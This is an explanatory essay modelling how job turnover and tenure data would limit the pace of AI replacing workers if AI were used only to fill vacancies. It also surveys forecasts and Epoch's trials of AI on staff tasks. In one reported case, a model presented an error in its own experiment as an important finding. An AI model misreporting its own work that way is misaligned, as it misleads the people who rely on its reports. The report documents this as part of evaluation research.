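# Workforce turnover as a limit on how fast AI could replace workers

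## AI as a new hire: the question and the terms

Workforce turnover is the movement of people out of jobs and other people into them. It could limit how fast artificial intelligence (AI) replaces workers. Suppose AI could do most jobs, but employers gave it a job only when they would otherwise have looked for a person. AI could then replace workers no faster than jobs opened up.

### One firm, 100 jobs

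Suppose a firm employs 100 people and plans to stay that size, and an AI system that can do every job there comes on the market. The owners don't want to lay anyone off, so they decide that when someone leaves and the firm would normally hire a replacement, it may use AI instead. This rule is *hiring-only adoption*. In the first month, one person leaves for better pay, one retires, and the firm fires one for poor work. AI can therefore fill at most three posts that month, and the other 97 people keep their jobs however good or cheap the AI is.

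Labor statisticians call all three departures *separations*, a term that covers quits, layoffs and discharges, and other departures such as retirements and deaths. The *separation rate* is the month's separations as a percentage of employment. It is 3% at this firm, close to the American average. *Attrition* covers only departures that the employer did not initiate, mainly quits and retirements, so the firm's attrition for the month is two people. The rule depends on the number of open posts, which neither count measures exactly. A firm that discharges a bad salesman will want to replace him, but a firm that lays off ten people because orders have dried up will not, so those layoffs create no openings for AI. For the economy as a whole, the right figure probably lies between the attrition rate and the separation rate.

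The owners need not give every open post to AI. The law may require a licensed person in one of them, or customers may insist on a human being. The fraction of open posts that do go to AI is the *AI share of vacancies*, written φ (the Greek letter phi). With E people on the payroll and a monthly separation rate s, and with the firm refilling every post, the number of jobs that pass to AI in a month is

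φ × s × E.

If AI gets two of the three posts, φ is 2/3 and the product is 2/3 × 0.03 × 100 = 2. At φ = 1 the product is 3, which is the limit that turnover puts on replacement.

Three departures a month come to 36 a year, but they may open far fewer than 36 different posts because the same post can open more than once. The front-desk job can change hands four times in a year while the bookkeeper, who has been there for 22 years, stays. A worker's *tenure* is the time they have spent with their current employer. An *incumbent* is a worker who already holds the job when the technology arrives. All 100 of the firm's workers are incumbents on the day the AI comes on the market, and hiring-only adoption gives the longest protection to those who would have stayed for decades anyway.

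Turnover limits the pace of replacement only while the firm dismisses no one to make room for AI. If the owners dropped that rule, they could replace all 100 people in a month, whatever the separation rate. They may keep to it because of the *firing cost*, which is everything a firm loses by dismissing a worker, including severance pay, legal risk, lost know-how and damaged morale among the remaining staff. A large enough monthly saving from using AI in the post would outweigh this cost. A firm can also use AI alongside its current staff without waiting for a vacancy.

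### Why hiring looks like the natural way in

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, argues that AI of human ability would be easier for a company to take on than a person. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) uses artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean something like a system that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, those done mainly with information. A new employee needs a while to learn how a company works, but such a system could read all the company's messages and documents in minutes and immediately acquire whatever the firm's other AI workers had learned.

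Hiring people is also risky because a bad hire hurts the employer. Patel compares it to a market for lemons, the economists' term (after bad used cars) for a market in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones. An employer who wants another copy of a model that already does good work avoids this risk. Companies hire people all the time despite these problems, so Patel expects them to find AI labor much easier to absorb.

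Patel concludes from this that existing models lack the necessary ability. People often explain the modest use of AI outside coding by saying that technologies take time to spread, an explanation Patel calls "cope". Patel argues that if the models really were like people on a server, companies would spend trillions of dollars a year on them, since knowledge workers earn tens of trillions in wages. By Patel's count, the AI labs' revenue fell short by a factor of ten thousand. This comparison somewhat overstates the case, because AI that did a job for a hundredth of the wage would bring in a hundredth of the revenue while replacing the same worker. Still, low prices alone could hardly account for a shortfall that large.

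Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whom Patel quotes, reaches the same conclusion by comparing AGI to immigrants. He answers the claim that new technologies take a long time to integrate into an economy by asking how skilled, experienced and enterprising immigrants integrate immediately. He argues that AGI will be able to do whatever they do.

The comparison works well for a single worker but less well for large numbers of them. An immigrant accountant starts work quickly because some firm had an accountant's post open, or because she set up her own firm. If millions of equally able accountants arrived in one week, each might still learn the job in days, but most would have no post unless employers dismissed the accountants they had or clients began to want far more accounting. Patel's argument has the same gap, because easy onboarding shortens the time it takes to fill an opening with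 AI but doesn't change the number of openings. Under hiring-only adoption, most openings come from turnover and the rest from the growth of firms.

Some forecasters expect employers to adopt AI at least partly by using it in place of new hires. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a survey of forecasts for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Tawil (2026) writes that employers might prefer to "hire" AI because it costs less, works around the clock, never joins a union, and requires no health insurance or payroll taxes. In one of Tawil's examples, which is close to pure hiring-only adoption, law firms, consultancies and banks might keep their experienced people and take on far fewer juniors each year. But the camp Tawil calls "the alarmed", in which he places Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and the economist Anton Korinek, also expects large layoffs, and where those happen, turnover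 no longer limits how fast AI can replace workers.

### The view that organizations set the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University think it is wrong, or at least decades too early, to picture AI as a new colleague. The Berkman Klein Center (2025), a research center at Harvard, sums up their essay "AI as Normal Technology" as a comparison of AI with electricity. Electricity, like computing, is a *general-purpose technology*, one that most of the economy uses and that prompts further inventions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects on the economy to take decades because *diffusion*, the spread of a technology among the firms or people who could use it, is slow.

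Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an account of the essay, describes four steps. Researchers invent a method, companies build products on it, people and firms adopt the products, and finally organizations, laws and habits adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor, who both reviewed the account in draft, use "diffusion" only for the last step, which is narrower than the usual meaning. Narayanan's conference slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the steps with software, where the language model comes first, then the AI code editor, then individuals who make simple apps with it.

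This is slow because developers learn from use. Epic, a company that sells software to hospitals, had a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests. According to Second Thoughts' account of the essay, the tool missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals and swamped doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor add that much of what an organization knows is tacit. This answers Patel's image of an AI that reads every file in minutes, because nobody has put the most useful knowledge in the files. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay on to specify tasks and check the results. On that view, when a job opens at the firm of 100, the firm would probably hire another person and change what the job involves.

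Patel takes the slow uptake of AI so far as a sign that the models are weak, but Narayanan and Kapoor would expect it from strong models too. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they wrote that readers who had come to favor their thesis after being disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 might not have understood it. The crux is whether the AI or the firm has to adapt. Earlier technologies required firms to rearrange jobs around them, but Second Thoughts raises the possibility that a flexible enough AI could fit itself to existing jobs. The analogy with electricity would then be much weaker, and the supply of job openings would matter much more.

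In June 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated how long the delay might last. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines the *diffusion gap* as the time between the arrival of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and the point at which AI does half of them. Alexander gives a 25% chance that the gap is under 3 years and a 50% chance that it is under 10. He gives no 75% figure because he thinks other changes will have made the idea of diffusion obsolete by then. He starts from the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most of them. He says AI has so far spread faster than the PC in nearly every way, citing company revenue, so he takes 10 years as a rough middle guess.

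Narayanan and Kapoor dispute that comparison. In August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, compared with 20% for PCs after three years. But most people used it rarely, so it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours, and a PC cost far more to try. They argue that, depending on the measure, AI may have spread more slowly than PCs. Those figures are more than two years old, but the choice of measure matters more for replacement than their age does, because a worker who occasionally consults a chatbot counts as having adopted AI even though it has replaced no one.

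Alexander's main argument for a gap shorter than ten years is that AI could manage its own introduction. A company that adopted computers needed an IT department, security experts and special software, but a sufficiently able AI could do all that work itself and also train the human staff. The main argument for a longer gap is regulation, which accounts for almost all the probability Alexander assigns to gaps of more than ten years. Neither argument involves waiting for workers to leave. But at a firm of 100 knowledge workers, the diffusion gap would close only when AI had taken over 50 of the posts. Under hiring-only adoption, no regulator or software could make that happen faster than posts became vacant.

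### How close AI is to being such a hire

As of December 2026, the strongest public models are still some way from being workers a firm could use to fill a vacancy. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has run the closest thing to a trial period by giving models its own staff's tasks. In February, its researcher Anson Ho tried AI on the tasks of his own job, and it failed all of them. A later, larger test, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research on AI data centers. Each model got about as much context as a new hire would, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt with no human help.

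In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in October that the two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria Epoch would use to judge an employee. They warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier criteria. Any of the outputs would have gone back for revision if a person had submitted it. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. A manager can correct a beginner who makes such a mistake, but has to supervise constantly if the beginner doesn't recognize it as a mistake.

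The newest models were tested a month later. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, a large improvement on its predecessor in a few weeks, and two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would. In research, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying what mattered. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Epoch is one small research organization, and a single unaided attempt is a harsher test than most new employees face, so the result does not transfer directly to workplaces such as an insurance office.

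Other tests give a wider spread of answers, largely because they set different kinds of work. The AI company OpenAI built one from tasks that take professionals seven hours on average. Tawil reports that on a subset of 220 tasks, expert judges rated the answers of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as good as or better than the human ones 83% of the time. AI systems do worse on whole freelance projects. The Remote Labor Index has human evaluators compare AI deliverables with those of a paid professional, and when it was released, the best system matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* puts Claude Fable 5, an earlier model than the ones Epoch tested, at 15.8%. The share is low but rising fast. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges Fable 5.2 to be "almost" AGI, by a definition that covers intellectual tasks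 done at a computer and leaves out most actual jobs, in which the computer is one tool among many.

Part of what is missing may be the ability to learn on the job. Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist talked about having to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel argues that nobody would find it worthwhile to build a training program for that laboratory's way of preparing slides, and then another for its next small task, whereas a human assistant learns both from a few corrections. Most vacancies are for this sort of work, which involves many small judgments a day that differ from one employer to the next.

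Epoch's own practices fit its results. Hong and colleagues report that Epoch dropped basic chart drawing from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and that Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. Epoch also kept hiring people, and the newsletter in which Mantell and Stewart announced the October results advertised openings in research, design, product and media.

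## How often jobs open: turnover and tenure data

The 3% separation rate at the firm of 100 is close to the actual US rate in the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS). The federal Bureau of Labor Statistics runs the survey every month.

### How the survey counts hires and separations

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) draws on a sample of about 21,000 nonfarm business and government workplaces. Its technical note defines a hire as any addition to a workplace's payroll during the month, including part-time and seasonal workers and people the employer rehired after a layoff of more than a week.

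The bureau sorts separations by cause. Quits are voluntary departures other than retirements. Layoffs and discharges are departures the employer initiates, including firings for bad work, plant closures and the end of seasonal jobs. A small remainder, "other separations", covers retirements, deaths, disability and transfers to another site of the same firm. A waiter who starts and quits in the same month adds one hire and one separation, even though the restaurant ends the month with as many staff as it began with.

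The survey leaves out the self-employed, partners in unincorporated businesses and unpaid family workers. It counts temporary workers under the agency that pays them rather than the business where they work.

The published totals are estimates. New businesses take about a year to enter the list from which the bureau draws its sample, so the bureau uses a statistical model to estimate hires and separations at very young firms. It also adjusts hires and separations so that the difference between them agrees with the change in employment in a much larger payroll survey. The close match between the two totals is therefore partly a result of the method. Later revisions can be large. The annual revision in March 2026 lowered the estimate of job openings in January 2025 from 7.76 million to 7.43 million.

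### The totals for 2025 and October 2026

American employers had 63.0 million hires and 62.8 million separations in 2025. Quits accounted for 38.0 million separations, layoffs and discharges for 21.2 million, and other separations for 3.5 million. In an average month, 3.3% of workers left their employer, including 2.0% who quit, 1.1% who were laid off or discharged, and 0.2% who left for other reasons.

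Attrition, meaning quits and other separations, came to about 41.5 million departures over the year, or 2.2% of employment a month. All separations, including layoffs, came to 3.3% a month. Under hiring-only adoption, the number of posts AI could enter each month was therefore probably between 3.5 million and 5.2 million.

The high figure includes many departures that did not create an opening. When a ski resort lets its lift operators go in April, the bureau records layoffs, but the resort has no work for replacements until winter. Employers that are cutting staff may not replace the people who leave either. The federal separation rate rose from 1.1% a month in 2024 to 1.8% in 2025, when the Trump administration cut the federal workforce. In December 2025, federal agencies lost 58,000 people and hired 25,000.

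The hires rate is also 3.3% a month. Hires may be the more direct measure, since hiring-only adoption concerns posts for which a firm would have hired a person. But they include workers returning from a layoff or transferring from another site, cases where the employer wasn't looking for somebody new, so the true figure is probably below 3.3% on this measure too.

Net growth in employment adds very little to the supply of job openings. *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, puts average job growth in 2025 at only 9,700 a month, against more than 5 million monthly hires. Growth recovered to 86,000 a month in 2026, still less than 2% of hires. The other 98% of hires did not all replace someone who had left the same firm, since one company may hire 500 people to open a warehouse in the month that another cuts 500 jobs, leaving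 the national total unchanged.

The latest monthly figures are close to the average for 2025. In October 2026, employers made 5.4 million hires and recorded 5.2 million separations, again 3.3% of employment, according to *US job openings remain largely unchanged at 7.7 million in October* (Webindia123, 2026), which reports the bureau's release of December 1. About 3.3 million people quit, and 1.6 million were laid off or discharged. *Job openings jump in AI-vulnerable fields* (Irwin, 2026), an Axios article, reports that the layoff rate, at 1%, is near its historic low. The quits rate slipped to 2.1%.

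There were also 7.7 million job openings at the end of October, 4.6% of all filled and unfilled jobs and the highest rate since May 2024. This widely reported number is a poor guide to how many jobs fall open, because the bureau counts a position only if the employer is recruiting outsiders for it on the last business day of the month and the work could start within 30 days. The count therefore misses a job that opens on the 5th and is filled by the 25th, and it counts a job six times if it stays open for six months. Irwin notes that much of October's rise came from finance and professional services, white-collar fields that seem especially vulnerable to displacement by AI. That is evidence of demand for workers in those fields, but hiring may not rise with it. In finance and insurance, openings jumped from 129,000 in December 2025 to 313,000 in January 2026 while hires fell from 136,000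 to 113,000.

Payroll records show higher turnover than the JOLTS survey. ADP, a payroll company, divides the number of employees who leave their employer in a month by the number on the payroll the month before. ADP Research's *The other T word* (2025) puts private-sector turnover at an average of 5.4% a month in 2024, compared with 3.7% in JOLTS. ADP Research does not explain the gap. One possible cause is that casual workers drop off the payroll when they have no shifts, but managers answering the survey would not report them as having left. If so, the additional turnover creates few posts that AI could fill. If the additional departures are real, the supply of openings could be almost 50% larger than estimates based on JOLTS. Turnover has slowed on both measures since the early 2020s.

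### Industries differ by a factor of three or more

The national rate is an average across industries with very different turnover. More than one in twenty restaurant workers leave their jobs each month, compared with about one in seventy government workers. The rates below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Annual average total separations rates by industry and region, not seasonally adjusted*.

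| Industry | Monthly separation rate, 2021 | Monthly separation rate, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accommodation and food services | 7.1% | 5.5% |
| Professional and business services | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Retail trade | 5.4% | 3.8% |
| Health care and social assistance | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Information | 3.1% | 2.8% |
| Manufacturing | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Finance and insurance | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| Government | 1.5% | 1.5% |
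| All industries | 3.9% | 3.3% |

Much of the office work that AI does best is in the lower half of the table. An insurer loses about 2 of every 100 employees a month, while a hotel or restaurant loses between 5 and 6. If all employers followed hiring-only adoption, the jobs that AI is most able to do would open more slowly than kitchen and housekeeping jobs, which today's software cannot do.

Professional and business services have a rate of 4.6%, which is high for a sector that includes law firms, consultancies and software contractors, partly because the sector also includes temporary-help agencies. When an agency's employee finishes an assignment and gets no other, they leave the agency's payroll, and that counts as a separation for the sector. JOLTS publishes one rate for the whole sector, so the size of this effect is unclear, but turnover among a law firm's permanent staff is probably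 well below 4.6%. Counting temps as agency employees also lowers the rate in finance a little, because a temp who leaves a bank's office does not count among the bank's departures.

Industry is also only a rough stand-in for the kind of work people do. A hotel chain's accountants count toward accommodation, and a bank's security guards count toward finance.

### The long decline in turnover

The national separation rate fell from 3.9% in 2021 and 2022 to 3.6% in 2023 and 3.3% in 2024 and 2025. Part of this decline was a return from an unusual peak, when many workers changed jobs as the economy reopened after the pandemic. The quits rate reached 2.8% in 2022, according to ADP Research. But turnover then fell below its earlier level. At the end of 2024, the quits and hires rates were the lowest since 2013, when unemployment was 7% and quitting was much riskier.

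The fall was very uneven. Between 2021 and 2025 the rate fell by 1.6 percentage points each in restaurants, hotels and shops, by 0.1 points in finance and insurance, and not at all in government. Rates in the industries with the lowest turnover had little room to drop, so banks and public offices have about as many openings now as they did in the busiest hiring years on record, when they also had few.

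*Labor Market Fluidity and Economic Performance* (2014), by the economists Steven Davis and John Haltiwanger, describes a much longer decline. The rate of job reallocation, which adds up the jobs that growing firms create and shrinking firms destroy, fell by more than a quarter after 1990. The rate of worker reallocation, which adds up hires and separations, fell by more than a quarter after 2000. The declines occurred across states, industries and workers of every age and level of education, and were especially large among the young and the less educated. Davis and Haltiwanger attributed part of the decline to an aging workforce and a shift of employment toward older businesses, which hire and fire less than new ones.

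Fewer people are leaving their jobs, and fewer young firms are hiring staff for the first time. Both trends reduce the number of openings AI could fill.

### How long workers have been with their employers

Turnover data count departures but don't show whether the people leaving this month are the ones who arrived last month. To help fill that gap, the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks households every second January how long each wage and salary worker has been with their current employer. The bureau's *Employee Tenure in 2026* (2026) puts median tenure in January 2026 at 4.1 years, up from 3.9 years in 2024, so half of these workers had been with their employer for longer than 4.1 years. This was the first rise between surveys since 2012, according to EconoTimes' *Median U.S. Job Tenure Rebounds to 4.1 Years in January 2026* (2026).

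Tenure varies widely around the median. In January 2026, 20.6% of workers had been with their employer for a year or less, while about three in ten workers aged 25 and over had been with theirs for ten years or more (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *30 percent of workers age 25 and over had been with employer*). In January 2024, 36% of workers had been with their employer for less than three years and 10% for twenty years or more (Bureau of Labor Statistics).

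Age accounts for much of the variation in tenure. Median tenure was 3.0 years among workers aged 25 to 34 and 9.6 years among those aged 55 to 64. Three quarters of teenage workers had been with their employer for a year or less, compared with 9.2% of workers aged 55 to 64. More than half of those aged 60 to 64 had been with the same employer for at least ten years. If AI took over jobs only when they became vacant, it would take over young workers' jobs long before it reached most older workers' jobs.

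Tenure also varies by occupation. In 2026 the median was 6.1 years for managers and 2.2 years for workers who prepare and serve food. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Median years of tenure with current employer* gives figures for narrower occupations up to January 2024.

| Occupation | Median tenure, 2014 (years) | Median tenure, 2024 (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 6.9 | 5.7 |
| Business and financial operations | 5.0 | 4.5 |
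| Computer and mathematical | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Legal | 5.4 | 4.0 |
| Office and administrative support | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Sales | 4.0 for sales and office work together | 3.3 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| All workers | 4.6 | 3.9 |

Clerks and administrative assistants, whose work is among the easiest for AI to take on, stay with an employer for less time than the average worker. Programmers stay only slightly longer than average. Of these groups, managers stay longest, and their jobs consist largely of responsibility for other people's work. So in a bank with low overall turnover, clerical jobs probably open more often than the bank's average and senior jobs less often.

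Tenure has not risen as much as the long fall in turnover might suggest. The share of men aged 25 and over with at least ten years at their employer fell from 38% in 1983 to 32% in 2004 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2004) and was 31.1% in 2026. The share for women rose from 25% in 1983 to 29% in 2004 and has stayed there. Median tenure among workers aged 45 to 54 fell from 8.3 years in 1996 to 7.0 years in 2026, EconoTimes reports. Turnover can fall without long tenures becoming more common if the decline is mostly in very short jobs, and the steep drop in restaurant and shop turnover since 2021 would fit that explanation. On this reading, the group of long-serving workers whom hiring-only adoption would protect the longest is about as large as it was twenty years ago.

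### Europe and Japan

Jobs open less often in most other rich countries. National surveys compiled by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) show that around 2020 the average employee had been with the same employer for about 11 years in Germany and France and about 12 in Italy. These figures are means, which a few very long careers pull upward, so they cannot be compared directly with the American median of 4.1 years. The American distribution for 2024 implies a mean of between seven and eight years, so the gap is three or four years, much smaller than a comparison with the median suggests.

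Average job tenure varies widely within Europe. It was about 8 years in Britain and about 7 in Denmark, where employers can dismiss people fairly easily and the state supports them generously while they look for work. Under hiring-only adoption, AI could enter Danish firms about as fast as American ones, but Italian firms much more slowly.

Japan's government puts average tenure at about 12 years, similar to Italy's. Its survey covers full-time employees at workplaces with ten or more regular staff. It leaves out many part-time workers, whose jobs turn over most often, so the average for all workers would be lower. But the figure may be too low for office staff at large companies, who have traditionally joined straight from school or university and stayed.

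### What the data miss

JOLTS does not count moves within a workplace. Suppose a claims supervisor at an insurer retires, and the firm promotes a clerk to replace her and hires a new clerk from outside. JOLTS records one separation and one hire, although both posts have new people in them. That is the right number of openings for outsiders, but the opening is for a clerk. An AI that could do only the clerk's work could therefore fill it, even though the person who left was a supervisor. Tenure data also miss these internal moves. *Employee Tenure (Still) Averages Four Years*, an article on Oregon's labor market, gives the example of managers, whose long tenure can include years in a junior role at the same company.

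When a worker transfers between two sites of one company, the bureau records a separation at the old site and a hire at the new one, even though the worker never left the company.

Annual separations overstate how many different posts AI could enter, because some posts turn over repeatedly. Separations of 3.3% a month add up to about 40% of employment over a year, but only 20.6% of workers were in their first year in January 2026. That share would have been around 40% if every departure had opened a different post and employers had refilled them all. Some of the difference comes from the surveys themselves. The tenure question covers only a worker's main job, a January survey misses most summer and Christmas staff, and someone returning after a short layoff may count the whole period as unbroken. The rest comes from repeated turnover, as when a front-desk job changes hands four times while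 the bookkeeper stays. The share of posts that open at least once a year is therefore probably closer to one in five than to two in five. Once AI takes over a post like the front-desk job, that post also stops adding to turnover.

JOLTS also does not show what happens to a job after its holder leaves. It counts a salesman whom the firm fires and replaces the same way as one whose job the firm has abolished. A separate survey of displaced workers does ask about abolished jobs. Its main figures, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics defines them, cover people who had spent at least three years in a job that they lost or left because the plant closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished their position or shift. Those figures leave out recent hires and the case that matters most under hiring-only adoption, in which someone quits for her own reasons and the firm gives her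 work to AI.

In JOLTS that case would appear as a quit with no hire after it. If many firms did the same, hires would fall below separations while layoffs stayed low. In October 2026 layoffs were low, but hires exceeded separations by about 200,000. The bureau makes that difference agree with its payroll survey, so it measures employment growth, and new jobs elsewhere in the economy could hide many posts that employers had filled with AI instead of a new hire.

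## The adoption curve if AI entered only through hiring

Separations add up to about 40% of employment over a year, but AI would take longer than two and a half years to hold every job, even if employers gave it each one that opened. The 40% counts a post like the front-desk job every time it changes hands, although AI could take it only once. Fewer jobs would open as AI filled more of them.

### One opening rate for every job

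In the simplest model, every job that a person holds has the same chance s of opening in any month. Let H(t) be the share of jobs that people still hold t months after AI comes on the market, starting at H = 1. In a month, a share sH of all jobs opens. AI takes a fraction φ of those openings, so H changes at the rate

dH/dt = −φsH,

and the solution is

H(t) = exp(−φst).

Each month AI takes over a fixed fraction of the jobs that people still hold, so it takes over fewer jobs as that number falls. The number of jobs held by people therefore falls exponentially. With φ = 1 and s = 3.3%, AI holds 33% of jobs after one year and 55% after two. After 30 months it holds 63%, whereas adding up the monthly rates would give about 100%.

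The time AI needs to reach a share p of the jobs is −ln(1 − p)/(φs), where ln is the natural logarithm. For half the jobs this is 0.693/0.033, or 21 months. For 90% it is 2.303/0.033, or about 70 months, so going from half to 90% takes more than twice as long as reaching half. Only the product of φ and s matters. If AI filled half the openings instead of all of them, these times would double to 42 and 140 months.

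Layoffs often leave no job to fill, so the slower estimate counts only attrition, at 2.2% a month. At that rate, AI would take 32 months to fill half the jobs and 105 months to fill 90%. The October 2026 figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics put attrition at 2.3%, which would shorten the time to fill half the jobs to 30 months.

The same formula gives much longer times where people rarely leave their jobs. The monthly quit rate in 2025 averaged 1.3% in finance and insurance and 0.8% in government, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Annual average quits rates by industry and region, not seasonally adjusted*. Other separations, such as retirements, add 0.3 percentage points in each.

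| Jobs and departures counted | Monthly rate | Years until AI holds 50% | Years until AI holds 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs, all separations | 3.3% | 1.8 | 5.8 |
| All jobs, attrition only | 2.2% | 2.6 | 8.7 |
| Finance and insurance, all separations | 2.1% | 2.8 | 9.1 |
| Finance and insurance, attrition only | 1.6% | 3.6 | 12.0 |
| Government, all separations | 1.5% | 3.9 | 12.8 |
| Government, attrition only | 1.1% | 5.3 | 17.4 |

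A government that replaced workers with AI only as they left would need more than 17 years to fill 90% of its jobs with AI, even if AI could do every job from the first day and no agency hired another person.

All these times are probably too short, because they assume that every job in a row of the table is equally likely to open. Tenure data show that some jobs open far more often than others. If all jobs opened at 3.3% a month, 33% of workers would have been with their employer for a year or less, but the actual share was 22.2% in January 2024 and 20.6% in January 2026. About 2% would have been there for ten years or more, compared with an actual 26% in 2024. Only one worker in 2,750 would have reached twenty years, compared with an actual one in ten.

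### Reading the wait from job tenure

Tenure data can also replace the single rate. They record how long workers have been with their employers, while the adoption curve depends on how much longer they will stay. Renewal theory, the branch of probability that studies recurring events, relates the two.

Suppose one person holds a job for exactly ten years, and a survey interviewer calls on a random day during that time. The interviewer is as likely to arrive with three years gone and seven to go as with seven gone and three to go. The same symmetry holds for a stay of any length. So if the labor market is in a steady state, with people starting and ending jobs in the same pattern year after year, the time that jobs have been held and the time until they next open have the same distribution across the whole economy. Its density at x years is

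(1 − F(x))/μ,

where F(x) is the share of all stays that last x years or less and μ is the average length of a stay. A stay can contribute to the count at x years only if it lasts longer than x, hence the 1 − F(x).

Demographers use the same result for human populations. *Stationary Population Dynamics Reveal a Structural Typology of Global Aging* credits Brouard and Carey with discovering it independently, and gives the example that if 2% of a stationary population are under age 3, then 2% have no more than three years left to live. For jobs, a hire corresponds to a birth and a separation to a death.

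The share of jobs that will open within t years therefore equals the share of workers whose tenure is below t. If AI takes every opening, it will hold that share of jobs after t years, and will reach half of all jobs after a period equal to median tenure, which was 3.9 years in the 2024 survey and 4.1 in the 2026 survey. The rest of the curve comes from the full tenure distribution that the Bureau of Labor Statistics published for January 2024.

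| Years after AI arrives | AI's share if all jobs open at 3.3% a month | AI's share read from 2024 tenure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 22% |
| 2 | 55% | 30% |
| 3 | 70% | 36% |
| 5 | 86% | 54% |
| 10 | 98% | 74% |
| 15 | 99.7% | 84% |
| 20 | more than 99.9% | 90% |

The tenure column is only approximate between three and five years. It passes 50% somewhat later than the median of 3.9 years implies, probably because people give longer tenures in whole years and the bureau allows for this rounding when it calculates the median. The difference between the columns in later years is more important. With a single rate, AI would hold 90% of jobs in under six years. With the tenure figures, reaching 90% would take twenty years, and people would still hold a quarter of all jobs after ten.

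The match between past and future tenure holds for the workforce as a whole but not for any one person or age group. A 62-year-old who has been at her firm for 25 years will almost certainly not stay another 25, while a 24-year-old who started last month may stay for 30. These differences balance out across the economy, but using the past tenure of workers over 55 to predict when their jobs will open would greatly overestimate the wait.

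If 3.3% of jobs open each month, the average stay lasts 1/0.033 months, or two and a half years, counting the many stays that last only a few weeks. The average wait for the jobs that exist on a given day to open is much longer, because a random day is more likely to fall within a long stay than a short one. For example, if a front-desk job changes hands four times a year and a bookkeeper stays for 22 years, the two jobs have 89 occupants between them over those 22 years, and the average occupant stays six months. Yet on any given day, one of the two jobs is in the middle of a 22-year stay. Economists met the same problem in unemployment data, and Salant's *Search Theory and Duration Data* (1977) begins with an introduction to sampling from populations that are biased by length in this way. The average wait until a job opens equals average tenure, which in the United States is between seven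 and eight years, three times the length of the average stay.

The estimates are also longer for the industries where AI is most useful, because workers there tend to stay longer with their employers. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, median tenure in January 2026 was 5.0 years in financial activities, which includes real estate, 5.6 years in the public sector and 7.0 years in the federal government. It was 4.9 years in management, professional and related occupations, the group closest to knowledge work, and only 2.4 years in leisure and hospitality. If each group were in its own steady state, half of its jobs would open within its median tenure. These figures are rougher than the national one, though, because people also move between industries and occupations.

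### Jobs that open constantly and jobs that rarely open

A picture with just two kinds of job can reconcile the monthly turnover rate with the tenure data. Suppose 27% of jobs open at a rate of 10% a month, so that the average occupant stays ten months, while the other 73% open at 0.82% a month and the average occupant stays about ten years. The overall rate is 0.27 × 10% + 0.73 × 0.82%, which is 3.3%. If AI takes every opening, the share of jobs that people still hold is

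H(t) = 0.27 exp(−0.10t) + 0.73 exp(−0.0082t).

In this formula, the share of jobs not yet held by AI falls to half after 47 months (3.9 years). The formula's three parameters were chosen to match the overall turnover rate and median tenure. It also comes within about a percentage point of the 2024 tenure figures at 10, 15 and 20 years. It is too fast early on, giving AI 45% of jobs after three years, compared with 36% based on the tenure data. The formula is approximate because it divides jobs into two groups, while real jobs have a range of turnover rates.

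The fast group makes up about a quarter of the jobs but supplies more than four fifths of the openings, 2.7 of the 3.3 percentage points. AI would hold half of these jobs within seven months and 90% within two years. In the slow group, reaching those shares would take 7 years and 23 years. AI would spread at about the pace the single-rate model predicts early on, then slow sharply as the fast jobs ran out, so extrapolating from the first year would make the remaining adoption seem much closer than it was.

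The headline turnover rate is therefore a poor guide to how long replacement would take. In the single-rate formula, using ADP's higher figure of 5.4% a month for all jobs would cut the time for AI to reach half of jobs from 21 months to 13. But if the additional departures all came from jobs that already turn over fast, such as casual restaurant shifts, AI would reach that point less than a month sooner in the two-group model, because almost all the waiting is for the other 73% of jobs. That wait would shorten only if people in long-held jobs left more often.

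### If employers adopt slowly

So far AI has taken every opening from the first day. Patel gives a reason to think that φ could be close to 1 almost immediately, which is that firms would find AI easier to take on than a new employee. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect φ to stay low for a long time while organizations worked out what to do with the technology. If φ changes over time, the model needs only one adjustment. Replace φt with the running total of φ,

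Φ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ φ(u) du,

so that H(t) = exp(−sΦ(t)). Φ is the length of time at full adoption that would have had the same effect. Two years with φ at a half, for example, count as one year.

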